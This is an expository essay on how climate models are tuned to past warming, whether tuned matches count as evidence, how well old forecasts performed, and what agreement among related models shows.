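The two centres with "None" in both columns mainly produce forecasts for the coming days or months, so they can test their models against new weather. The other four centres study longer-term climate change, and all four restricted aerosol forcing in some way. Modellers at the Department of Energy adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds if it seemed too strong to fit the observed warming. The National Center for Atmospheric Research took its limit from the IPCC's 2013 report. Schmidt adds in *Response to reviewers* that the centre also considered that a model with stronger aerosol cooling would need an implausibly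 high sensitivity to reproduce past temperatures.

GFDL's approach was less direct. Its previous model had simulated past warming reasonably well, so for CM3 the developers chose a version whose ratio of forcing to sensitivity was similar, though about 15% lower. This did not guarantee a good match, because the earlier model warmed more than observed and CM3 warmed less. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that GFDL has since described considering the temperature record when tuning both aerosol forcing and sensitivity.

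Steven Sherwood, a climate scientist who reviewed the paper, thought its information on the tuning of aerosol effects was probably the most important part. He warned that many people might assume the aerosol forcing in these models was independent evidence about the real forcing. If a modelling centre limits aerosol cooling because stronger cooling would conflict with past warming, its model provides little new evidence against strong cooling.

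The journal editor who handled the paper took a middle position in a blog post, *practice and philosophy of climate* (2017). He was sure that modellers do not simulate the twentieth century repeatedly, adjusting parameters until the result fits. That would be very slow, because the ocean needs hundreds or thousands of simulated years to settle before each attempt. But he had seen groups simulate the twentieth century partway through development, get a poor result and redesign part of the model. He slightly preferred the view of Isaac Held, another climate scientist, that the way modellers develop and evaluate models probably builds some of the warming into them. Even so, he thought it might be close enough to the truth to call the models untuned.

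### The Max Planck case

Mauritsen and Roeckner give an unusually full account of deliberate tuning to past warming. In 2013, their group at the Max Planck Institute finished correcting several programming errors in the atmospheric part of its climate model. The corrected version had a climate sensitivity of about 7 °C, up from about 3.5 °C in the old version, because low clouds over the tropical oceans disappeared quickly as the simulated world warmed, letting in more sunlight.

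The old model already warmed more than the real world had over the twentieth century, so doubling the sensitivity was bound to make the mismatch worse. The group did not want to put the programming errors back and had no plans to add aerosol effects that could have offset the warming, so they decided to lower the sensitivity. They aimed for 3 °C and discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner say these figures came from the group's experience, not from a careful calculation of what past warming required.

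Measuring sensitivity in the full model would have taken weeks or months each time, so the modelers ran only the atmosphere, once above observed sea surface temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer, and compared how much energy it lost to space. Both runs could finish overnight, so they could check each change the next day. The corrected atmosphere lost only about half as much extra energy per degree of warming as the old one, so they estimated that its sensitivity was twice as high.

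The most effective change was to the mixing between shallow clouds and the air around them. In the corrected model, weak mixing left almost all of the low cloud in the bottom kilometre of the atmosphere. Warming dried this layer and removed much of the cloud. Stronger mixing carried more moisture to heights of 1 to 3 km, where clouds could form and tended to increase with warming. This increase partly offset the loss below.

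As the group made other changes, the sensitivity rose again to nearly 5 °C, and a run of the full model confirmed 4.8 °C. The group traced the increase to particular settings, but reversing it left the model with sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land. Some of the adjustments conflicted. More ice in high-latitude clouds lowered the sensitivity, but icy clouds reflect less sunlight than liquid ones, so the Arctic Ocean absorbed more of it and lost sea ice. The group eventually found a workable compromise by also changing how low sheets of cloud form beneath a layer of warmer air.

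The final sensitivity was about 2.8 °C. *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2*, the general description of the finished model, states that the group took past warming into account when tuning it. The average of 100 simulations with a version that used this atmosphere followed the observed long-term warming very closely. Since the group had tuned the model to match past warming, this agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked. The final sensitivity is also not an independent estimate of the real one, because the group had chosen its target beforehand.

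Mauritsen and Roeckner also tested whether they could have kept the 7 °C sensitivity and offset the extra warming with strong aerosol cooling. They used a much simpler model, with one layer for the surface and one for the deep ocean, set up to behave like the full model. Raising its sensitivity to 7 °C produced about 0.5 °C too much warming. Increasing the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre removed that excess from the overall warming.

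But this made the simulated world too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse gas forcing kept rising, so the cooling could not offset the forcing equally well in every decade. Mauritsen and Roeckner see the same cold period in several high-sensitivity CMIP6 models. The error would not have shown up in the total warming or in Earth's energy imbalance in 2011, which was 0.76 watts per square metre in the standard version and 0.80 in the high-sensitivity version.

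The timing of past warming therefore limits how far modellers can use aerosols to hide a high sensitivity. A smaller excess in sensitivity would be easier to hide. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that a stronger pattern effect could also reduce simulated past warming while keeping its timing realistic. The pattern effect is the dependence of Earth's energy loss on where the surface warms.

They also wonder whether other groups have quietly abandoned models with high sensitivity. If small development choices vary at random, a few models should have very high sensitivity, but CMIP3 and CMIP5 contained fewer of these than expected. Their own 7 °C version, for example, never reached the public archive. But there may have been too few models to produce an extreme one. When Sherwood asked about the six American centres, Schmidt replied that he and his co-authors knew of none that had discarded a workable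 version because of its sensitivity.

### Documentation and automatic tuning

It is hard to tell how common these practices are, because for a long time few groups documented them. CMIP5 did not require modellers to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that many modellers saw tuning as engineering unworthy of a scientific paper, and that some may have feared helping people who dispute climate projections. Hourdin and colleagues asked every group in CMIP6 to publish its tuning targets and explain whether it had used the twentieth-century trend. Schmidt and colleagues made a similar request, and also wanted modellers to list the quantities they monitor but do not tune to.

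Computers now do some of the tuning. *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization* quotes the Max Planck group's 2012 description of its method as "artisanal", because people made each adjustment and judged each result by hand. Researchers can instead define a numerical measure of the model's mismatch with chosen observations and have an algorithm search for settings that reduce it. Climate models are too slow for thousands of trials, so researchers often train a fast statistical substitute, called an emulator, on a limited number of runs. *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility* describes how researchers used emulators to adjust cloud formulas in two French models. They compared each formula with detailed simulations of clouds and looked for the range of settings that matched acceptably.

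*Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* combines automatic tuning with a machine-learning method for discovering equations. It uses ICON, a model whose formulas for small-scale processes still closely follow those of the older Max Planck model. For comparison, its developers also tuned ICON by hand, varying 13 parameters and using about 300 simulations, to correct the energy flows at the top of the atmosphere and raise global cloud cover, which was too low at 59.3%.

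When an algorithm tunes a model, people still choose the observations and how much weight each gets, so they still have to decide whether past warming should be a target. Hourdin and colleagues think that putting these choices into numbers makes tuning easier to inspect and repeat. They also warn that an algorithm may fit its targets by making errors cancel out, and that if every modeling group adopted the same targets, their models would agree more closely without being any more accurate.

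## Can data used to tune a model also support it?

A tuned model's match with past warming can still be evidence for the model. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily modellers could have tuned a wrong model to match equally well, which nobody knows precisely for full climate models. Forecasts published before the warming happened avoid this problem, because modellers could not have tuned them to temperatures that had not yet been measured.

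### The charge of circularity

In 1998, Simon Shackley and colleagues reported that some commentators saw an "unscientific circularity" in climate modellers' arguments. Modellers presented good simulations as successes, although important parts of them relied on tuning. Climate scientists have expressed the same worry, and *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) quotes several statements of it, including one from the IPCC's 2007 chapter on evaluating models. According to that chapter, if modellers tuned a model to an observation, agreement with the observation "cannot be used to build confidence in that model".

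Using the same data both to tune a model and to support it is called double-counting. The rule against it requires evidence to be use-novel, meaning that nobody built the theory to fit it. Use-novel evidence can be old. Astronomers already knew of an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein developed general relativity, but the oddity counts as use-novel because he did not use it to build the theory. The philosopher Ronald Giere defended the rule by arguing that facts built into a hypothesis never had a chance of refuting it.

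John Worrall, an early defender of use-novelty, holds a more careful version of the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates it with the wave theory of light. The theory's core claim, that light is a wave, does not specify the wavelength of each colour. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands support that wavelength if we already have reason to accept the wave theory, but they do not support the theory itself. Similarly, if modellers chose an aerosol forcing to match past warming, the match supports that choice only if there is separate reason to trust the rest of the model.

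### How tuning data can favour one model

Steele and Werndl argue that data used to tune a model can also support the rest of the model. They treat a model with adjustable numbers as a family of hypotheses, one for each combination of settings. Each hypothesis is that the model with those settings describes how the observations arose, apart from some random error.

Tuning then means comparing these hypotheses by their likelihood ratios, so the observations used to choose the best settings also support those settings over the others. Steele and Werndl expect little disagreement about this.

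The disputed step compares whole models. The probability of the data under a model is an average over its settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was before anyone looked at the data. For a model B with settings B₁ to Bₙ and data E:

P(E | B) = P(E | B₁) × P(B₁ | B) + … + P(E | Bₙ) × P(Bₙ | B)

If this average is higher for B than for a rival, the data favour B. The same calculation shows which of B's settings are best, so it uses the data both to tune B and to compare it with the rival, but counts them only once.

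Suppose models A and B each have ten possible settings, all equally probable beforehand, and that one setting of A and five settings of B fit the temperature record. The record has the same probability p under every setting that fits and probability zero under the rest. Its probability is then 0.1p under A and 0.5p under B, so it favours B by five to one. After tuning, both models fit the record equally well, so someone who saw only the tuned versions would miss this difference.

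The ratio falls to 2.9 if the settings that don't fit make the record a tenth as probable as those that do, rather than impossible. If physical measurements had already given A's one good setting a probability of 0.5, the record would support both models equally. The calculation also penalises a model that modellers can tune to match anything. If each of A's ten settings produced a different temperature record, A could fit any of those records, but it would give each only a tenth of its probability.

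Steele and Werndl find this kind of reasoning in published climate research. In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann compared simple climate models that included only human influences with others that also included natural ones. They tried climate sensitivities from 1 to 5 °C and aerosol forcings from 0 to −3 watts per square metre, and kept the versions that matched past temperatures about as well as the best one. All of these included natural influences and had aerosol forcings between 0 and −1.5. The same temperature data had both narrowed the aerosol range and favoured the models with natural influences.

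A modeller can still count data twice by mistake. If she already favours B by five to one because of the temperature record, and then applies the record again, the ratio becomes 25 to one. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring and some hair at the crime scene, and then cites them as further proof. Climate modellers could easily make this mistake, because they have presumably already dismissed many kinds of model that could not match the record. To avoid it, they would have to estimate how plausible each model would have seemed to someone who had never seen the record. Steele and Werndl admit that it is unclear how to do this.

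### A favoured model can still be inadequate

A ratio of five to one for B over A does not show that either model can predict future warming, because B may be better than A and still be too inaccurate. Steele and Werndl follow Parker in asking whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as predicting the change in global temperature over the next fifty years to within half a degree.

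To find out whether the record supports B overall, we also need the record's probability if neither model is right. Suppose that A, B and "neither" are initially equally probable, and that the record is certain under any setting that fits. If the record has a probability of 0.1 under "neither", it supports B over the alternatives by five to one. If it is certain under "neither", the ratio is 0.91, and the record counts slightly against B. But that probability is very hard to estimate, because "neither" means only that something else is true.

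Some climate scientists also doubt that past data are relevant to forecasts. David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that the future climate will be a "never before experienced state of the system", so past data can neither tune nor confirm a forecast. If they are right, every likelihood ratio in these comparisons is 1. One reason for doubt is that models get actual temperatures wrong by several degrees in many regions, although they simulate changes in temperature much better. They may be missing processes that will matter more as the world warms. Other climate scientists, including Knutti, treat past warming as relevant.

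Steele and Werndl take no side in this dispute. They point out that keeping some past data for testing, as the rule against double-counting requires, would not solve either problem.

### Classical tests and cross-validation

Many scientists instead use classical statistics, judging a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions. *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Steele and Werndl 2016) examines whether classical methods follow the rule.

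In 2007, Stone and colleagues used the same temperature data to tune a set of models and to choose among them. They took fingerprints for greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution, volcanoes and the sun, and estimated how strong each had to be to fit global temperatures from 1940 to 2005. Including or omitting each cause gives 16 possible models. The 95% confidence intervals for greenhouse gases, sulphates and volcanoes excluded zero, but the one for the sun did not, so they preferred the model with only the first three causes. This kind of test assumes that the model with all four causes is true, so it can't show whether all 16 share a fault.

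Cross-validation comes closer to following the rule. Researchers leave out one observation, tune the model to the rest, and measure the model's error in predicting the missing one. They repeat this for every observation and average the errors. No observation is used to tune the model that predicts it, although every observation is eventually used for both tuning and testing. The method assumes that observations are independent, but global temperatures in successive years are related, so a missing year is easier to predict than a new one.

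Other methods use all the data for both purposes and then apply a penalty. For n observations and p adjustable numbers, the corrected Akaike information criterion gives this score:

−ln(L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1)/(n(n − p − 1))

L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting settings, and lower scores are better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the other two correct for measuring the fit on the same data used for tuning. With 50 observations, a model with four adjustable numbers must make the data about ten times as probable as a model with two does to get the same score. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a similar method, it must make the data 50 times as probable.

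These methods disagree about how much to discount a tuned match, but none reduces its value to zero. The IPCC's 2013 report, which Steele and Werndl quote, went further and ruled out using tuned quantities to evaluate models. The penalties are hard to apply to a full climate model because modellers also choose which formulas and processes to include, and p does not count those choices. Steele and Werndl agree that if modellers add something physically implausible just to improve the fit, the model may become less reliable overall.

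### Why an untuned match may count for more

The philosopher Mathias Frisch rejects both the ban on double-counting and the view that tuning is just ordinary hypothesis testing. In his talk *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (2014), he argues that successful predictions sometimes support a model more than a tuned match does, and that this is true in climate modelling. He explains in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014) that a successful prediction can be evidence that a model has good features that are hard to detect in any other way.

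A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows how a successful prediction could count for more than a fit to known data. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Even if their lists are identical, we would trust the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss more, because that person seems to have a reliable method. Marc Lange replied that the difference nearly disappears if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, because anyone can then see the pattern. This fits Frisch's view that prediction matters most when a theory's merits are hidden. A climate model can match past warming because its physics is right or because its errors cancel out, and modellers often can't tell which by inspecting it.

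Suppose half of all models are sound, and without tuning, a sound model matches past warming 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. A match by an untuned model then raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to 80%. If modellers can tune any model until it matches, a match leaves the probability at 50%.

Steele and Werndl's method gives the same answers here. Their earlier example differs because someone has tried all ten settings of each model and knows how many fit. That is possible with simple models like Harvey and Kaufmann's, but full climate models are too slow to run at every setting. Modelling groups usually publish one finished version, and nobody knows how many alternatives would also have matched the data. In that situation, it makes sense to give more weight to a match with data that weren't used for tuning, as Frisch recommends.

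Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, agrees that novelty matters, but thinks severity matters most and calls the correlation between the two "imperfect". A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. In one of her examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone calculates a class's average test score from the students' results. The calculated average will fit the results whatever they are, so Giere's argument would imply that the results can't support it. But a false claim about the average would not have fitted the results, so the calculated average has passed a very severe test.

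Her contrasting example is a study that compared many aspects of infants' upbringing with their later behaviour. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A researcher who chose one of them afterwards and proposed a hypothesis to fit it would not have tested that hypothesis severely.

Tuned climate models fall between these cases. Tuning doesn't guarantee a match with the observed warming, since the CMIP5 models simulated from 0.25 to 1.17 °C of warming over the twentieth century, according to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2016). But the total warming is a weak test of climate sensitivity, because stronger aerosol cooling can offset the extra warming from a higher sensitivity. It is a more severe test of whether natural causes alone can explain the warming, because simulations without human influences produce far less warming than was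 observed.

For the conclusion that the world has warmed, Parker argues that the evidence is good even by Mayo's demanding standard.

### Forecasts made before the warming

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked old forecasts against later temperatures. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. Adding the main projections from the first three IPCC reports brought the total to 17. Each comparison ran from publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came first. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to tell much.

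They first compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. They counted a projection as consistent if the 95% uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

This test mixes two questions, because a model can be right about the climate and still miss if its authors misjudge future emissions. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of human-caused forcing. They converted it into degrees using 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide:

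implied response = 3.7 × warming / change in forcing

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both measures, but individual scores varied widely:

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
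|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and others, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and others, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Hansen's 1988 projection became famous because he presented it to the US Congress. Scenario B, which he considered the most plausible of three, overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 20% too high. Hausfather and colleagues found this consistent with observations once they allowed for uncertainty.

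The forecasts from the 1970s are especially good evidence against the charge of circularity. At the time, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so modellers could not have based their forecasts of warming on the temperature record.

Even so, some of these forecasts were partly right by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made their response too strong. They also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, which made their total forcing too weak and offset the first error. A forecast can't be tuned to future temperatures, but its errors can still cancel, so the second test is a better check on the physics.

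The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 independent tests. Three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and two from his 1981 paper, and most of the early simple models took their climate sensitivity from a more complex model. The skill scores compare each projection with a forecast of no change, which is easy to beat once warming is under way, so high scores are less impressive for the later projections.

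The IPCC reused a selection of these projections in its 2021 report. A figure in that report, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, extends the temperature comparison to 2020 and uses HadCRUT5, a newer version of one of the five temperature records in the original study.

RealClimate (2019) concluded that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That is reasonable for the basic relation between forcing and global temperature, which old and new models share. But most of the old models were much simpler than current ones, so their success does not test the cloud formulas that modellers now tune. The uncertainties are also too wide to determine climate sensitivity. For example, the skill score for warming per unit of forcing in the IPCC's 2001 projection could be from −0.13 to 0.98.

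### Quantities that modellers did not tune

Modellers can also test a tuned model against observations they did not use as targets. The IPCC's 2013 report recommended this but warned that quantities closely related to the targets provide only weak tests. Models sometimes fail on other quantities, such as Arctic summer sea ice.

An untuned quantity also has to be relevant to the model's purpose. Steele and Werndl, again following Parker, give the example of rainfall. If scientists understand how changes in rainfall relate to changes in global temperature, past rainfall can help them judge a temperature forecast. Without that understanding, a good match on rainfall has no clear bearing on the forecast. As the three versions of GFDL's model showed, a model can match the recent climate and still be wrong about warming.

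Stratospheric cooling is a more useful test of what caused the warming. Even if a model's clouds or aerosols were tuned to match the observed surface warming, a brighter sun would not cool the model's stratosphere. But the cooling is weak evidence about climate sensitivity, since carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere in models with high and low sensitivity alike.

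## What does agreement among related climate models show?

Agreement among climate models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because many of them share code, formulas or designers. This overlap does little to weaken the case that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because laboratory experiments support the physics that the models share. It is a bigger problem for forecasts for a single region, which depend on parts of the models that are harder to check.

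In *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) searched six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles that treated agreement between models as a reason for confidence. They found only one limited attempt to develop a method for measuring how independent the models were.

### How models become relatives

The first working global models appeared in the mid-1950s, and by the 1960s four groups were trying to build realistic ones. Most later groups had close ties to the existing ones. Pirtle and colleagues, drawing on the historian Paul Edwards, write that new groups commonly began with a version of another group's model. Former students and junior researchers from the original groups started some of the others. Writing a whole model from scratch was slow and expensive, so few groups did it.

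Climate models are also modular. A group can take its atmosphere from one model and its ocean from another, or write its own code for a cloud formula that someone else published. The models' names often don't show these connections. Among the models in the IPCC's 2007 report, two Canadian entries were the same model at different resolutions, and so were two Japanese ones. A Norwegian model used the atmosphere component of a French model.

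Models with no common code can still share a weakness. Their developers may have tuned them to the same satellite data or adopted the same simplification. Pirtle and colleagues mention one model in which the ground is only 3.5 metres deep. If several groups chose the same depth, any error it caused would appear in all their models.

### Identifying relatives by their output

One way to find related models is to compare what they simulate. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) compared how surface temperature and precipitation varied across space and time in control simulations, which are runs without any change in forcing. They used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar models first, then the next most similar models or groups, until all the models belong to one tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did models with versions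 of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of a single model.

A follow-up on the next generation of models, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (2013), found that most were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. The new models agreed better with observations. A result that persists from one generation to the next therefore has the support of better models, but not independent confirmation.

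Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to measure the overlap. They compared 24 CMIP3 models with observations of the average climate from 1979 to 1999, using 35 quantities such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind. They mapped each model's errors for each quantity, and the models' maps had a lot in common. For precipitation from December to February, even the least typical model's map had a correlation of 0.52 with the average map for all the models.

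Pennell and Reichler then removed from each map the part that matched the average, to see what similarity remained. They calculated the correlation between every pair of models, arranged the results in a table, and found the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the models' error lies along one common pattern. The effective number of models is:

effective number = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

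If none of the 24 models' errors were correlated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the effective number would be 24. If all the error maps were identical, one eigenvalue would be 24 and the rest would be zero, giving an effective number of 1. If the models formed twelve pairs, with identical errors within each pair and uncorrelated errors between pairs, the effective number would be 12.

The actual result for the northern hemisphere was about 7.5. A second method, based on correlations between errors at distant places, gave about 9. These errors should be nearly uncorrelated across a large set of independent models, but a smaller set produces larger correlations by chance. By either method, a 25th model would have added only 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

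Closely related models explain only a little of this reduction. After Pennell and Reichler removed the average error, nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But leaving out six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10% of the total. Pennell and Reichler concluded that the whole set shared wider similarities.

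Chance could also explain the low number. Smooth maps, such as those of temperature high in the atmosphere, have few independent features, so two unrelated ones can easily look alike. If correlations between unrelated models were typically 0.3, whether positive or negative, the formula would reduce 24 models to 7.8. Consistent with this, Pennell and Reichler found much lower numbers for smooth quantities than for patchy ones like precipitation, with individual quantities ranging from about 3 to 15. They had tested both methods on artificial data and thought them reliable, but "about eight models" is still a rough figure. It also describes errors in simulating the present climate, and they acknowledge that a model's skill at this may have little to do with its skill at simulating trends.

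### Tracing the code

Similarity of output is an unreliable guide to whether climate models are related. Unrelated models may look alike because both are accurate, and a small change in the code may make closely related models look different. A more direct method is to trace where each model's code came from. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, did this for 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They relied mostly on scientific papers, CMIP records and the modelling centres' websites, because few groups publish their source code. They concentrated on the atmosphere, where differences in clouds cause most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity.

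Kuma and colleagues sorted the models into 14 families, each with one oldest ancestor. Kuma (2023), presenting the work under the same title a year later, counts 12 main families. The number depends partly on judgement. For example, two of the largest families have a common ancestor, but Kuma and colleagues separated them because they had split in the 1980s and had since become large and diverse.

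Those two families descend from models at the American National Center for Atmospheric Research and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Together with the British Hadley Centre's family, they accounted for about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6. The three largest families accounted for 50% in CMIP3 and 52% in CMIP5. The American code is public, and many European centres are licensed to use the European code, whereas some smaller families have been used only at the institute that created them. A family can therefore be large because its code is easy to obtain rather than because its results are better.

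A model's family is also sometimes a good guide to its climate sensitivity. In CMIP6, all the models in the Hadley family had above-average sensitivity, and all five models descended from one built at the University of California, Los Angeles, were below average. The two largest families had wide ranges, so belonging to one of them says little about a model's sensitivity. Shared code may explain why members of a family agree, but it evidently does not determine the answer when they disagree.

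### Giving models unequal votes

The simplest way to combine models is to give each an equal vote, which climate scientists call model democracy. Copies then get extra votes. A common alternative, which Benjamin Sanderson, Knutti and others developed, gives more weight to models that match observations and less to models that resemble others. The weight of model i is proportional to:

exp(−(Dᵢ/a)²) / (1 + sum over the other models j of exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/b)²))

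Dᵢ is model i's distance from observations and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j. The researcher chooses a and b, which set how large each distance has to be before it matters. If two models are identical and resemble no others, Sᵢⱼ is zero, the denominator is 2, and each gets half a vote. If they are instead a distance b apart, each gets about 0.73 of a vote. A model whose distance from observations equals a gets 37% of the weight of a perfect match, and one at twice that distance gets about 2%.

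Researchers can test such a scheme by treating one model as the real world and checking whether a weighted average of the others predicts that model's future climate better than a plain average does. But this test can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the model standing in for the real world has the same error.

Each part of the formula can also go wrong. Kuma and colleagues point out that a model may match today's climate because its errors cancel out, and weighting by skill then gives it more weight. Weighting by independence can lower the weight of a good model because other groups copied it for its quality. It can also raise the weight of an outlier that is different because it is wrong. If the weights depend on past warming, the weighted projections also depend on the temperature record.

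Kuma and colleagues instead weighted models only by their place in the family tree, not by skill. The oldest ancestors get equal weight, which is then divided at each branch among their descendants. They used this method to study the rise in average climate sensitivity between model generations, which was almost half a degree higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. The table shows the CMIP6 average minus the CMIP5 average, before and after weighting.

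| Quantity | Equal votes for every run | Weighted by code history |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide (W/m²) | 0.114 | 0.186 |
| Effect of clouds on energy loss (W/m² per °C) | 0.077 | −0.047 |
| Net response of energy loss (W/m² per °C) | 0.061 | −0.113 |

The weighting nearly eliminated the gap in sensitivity between the two generations of models, which suggests that much of the gap came from which families submitted the most runs, not from a general change in modellers' beliefs. However, the weighting widened the gaps in forcing and net response. Giving each institute or country equal weight made the two generations' responses to warming less alike on average, perhaps because institutes in several countries use the same code.

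None of this shows which average is closer to the truth. Removing duplicates corrects for some families having contributed more models than others, but the families could still share an error.

### Independent of what?

Calling two models independent can mean that knowing one gives you no information about the other, or that their errors are unrelated. Climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves complain that their colleagues often use the word without defining it. This ambiguity affects how we should interpret the correlated errors that Pennell and Reichler found.

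In one interpretation, each model's output is the truth plus its own error. If the errors are unrelated, the average gets closer to the truth as more models are added. Under this interpretation, correlated errors show that the models are not independent.

Annan and Hargreaves argue instead that the real climate is like one more member of the population that the models come from. On this view, modellers' many defensible choices produce a spread of simulated climates, and the real climate lies somewhere in that spread, not necessarily in the middle. Let T be the true value of some quantity, and let M₁ and M₂ be two models' values, all drawn independently from the same distribution with variance σ². The models' errors, M₁ − T and M₂ − T, each have variance 2σ². Because both errors contain the same T, their covariance is σ², so their correlation is σ²/(2σ²), or 0.5.

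On this picture, even models that share no code would have errors with a correlation of 0.5. Under the earlier formula for correlated estimates, the average of 24 models is then equivalent to the average of only 1.9 estimates with unrelated errors. A single model would typically miss the truth by 1.41σ, the average of 24 models by 1.02σ, and the average of a very large number of models by σ, so adding more than 24 would hardly help.

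Pennell and Reichler's results fit this explanation fairly well. When they left the average error in the maps, the correlation between two models' errors was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the quantity, and the effective number of models fell to between three and four. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives 3.6 effective models. So we would expect roughly this much common error even from unrelated models, as long as reality is like one more member of the population. The clusters of models from the same centre are better evidence that models are related.

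This is only partly reassuring, because correlated errors still limit how close the average can get to the truth. The picture also assumes that the real climate falls within the range of what modellers might have built, which would be false if every group had left out the same important process. Scientists can test this assumption for past climate by counting how often observations fall inside the models' range, but they cannot yet do so for future climate.

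### Agreement without independence

Pirtle and colleagues argue that agreement among models confirms a result only if the models are independent. They also argue that nobody could judge the quality of studies based on several models, because nobody had worked out how independent the models were. For agreement to mean anything, they write, "it must be at least possible for the models to disagree".

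Pirtle and colleagues use mostly regional examples. One study of the South Asian monsoon started with 22 models and kept the six that best reproduced twentieth-century monsoon rain. All six projected more rain in the future. A study of Arctic sea ice also selected six models for their match with the past, but only one model was in both groups. Pirtle and colleagues ask why the best models for one part of a connected climate system should be almost entirely different from the best models for another. If the models in each group perform well because they share some feature, that feature may also be why they agree.

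Pirtle and colleagues are right to require that disagreement be possible, but their stronger claim is not sound. In the worked example with a shared assumption, one yes had a likelihood ratio of 2.67 and three had a ratio of 3.83, so the second and third sources added some evidence even though they were far from independent. Partial dependence usually reduces the value of agreement without removing it, though further agreement can count against a hypothesis once it makes a shared failure more likely. Pirtle and colleagues' evidence supports the more modest conclusion that researchers who count agreeing models without looking at how the models are related cannot know how much the count is worth.

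*When Climate Models Agree* (Parker 2011) examines three ways that agreement among models might justify a prediction. The first is by showing that the prediction is probably true. If a collection probably contains at least one model that is right about a prediction, and all the models agree on it, then the prediction is probably true. This argument works even if the models are not independent, but it requires a reason to think that the collection probably contains a model that is right. That reason could be a long record of successful predictions of the same kind, or that the collection was designed to cover all the serious possibilities. Projections of the climate many decades ahead have no such record, and CMIP accepts models from whichever groups take part rather than selecting them to cover all the serious possibilities.

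The second is that agreement could justify a significant increase in confidence in a prediction. This requires agreement to be much more probable if the prediction is true than if it is false. That is hard to show when the models share errors, because they might well have agreed on a false prediction, and nobody knows how likely that was.

The third concerns what the philosopher Kent Staley calls security. A claim to have evidence is more secure if it would still hold if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. A second model could act as a backup, but only if the false assumption would not discredit both models.

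Parker calls her findings "disappointing". She concludes that none of the three arguments succeeds when present-day models agree on an interesting hypothesis about future climate change. Her conclusion covers only the arguments she considered, and only what agreement adds. A prediction may still have other support, such as well-tested physics, and her conclusion does not imply that the prediction is probably false.

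### Lloyd's defence of a common core

Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends agreement among models as evidence for what explains past warming, not for what will happen next. A correct explanation can still be a poor basis for prediction, which she illustrates with measles. The virus explains every case of the disease, but by her account exposure to it is a poor predictor of who will fall ill. Similarly, models might identify the right cause of the warming without being able to forecast its exact size.

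On the usual view, the less the models have in common, the more their agreement counts. The standard example is Jean Perrin's work on the number of molecules in a mole, where 13 methods gave about the same answer. Lloyd accepts that climate models are not independent enough for this kind of argument. Her argument instead starts from something they share, which she calls a causal core. Here, it is the set of equations that describe how greenhouse gases absorb and emit radiation.

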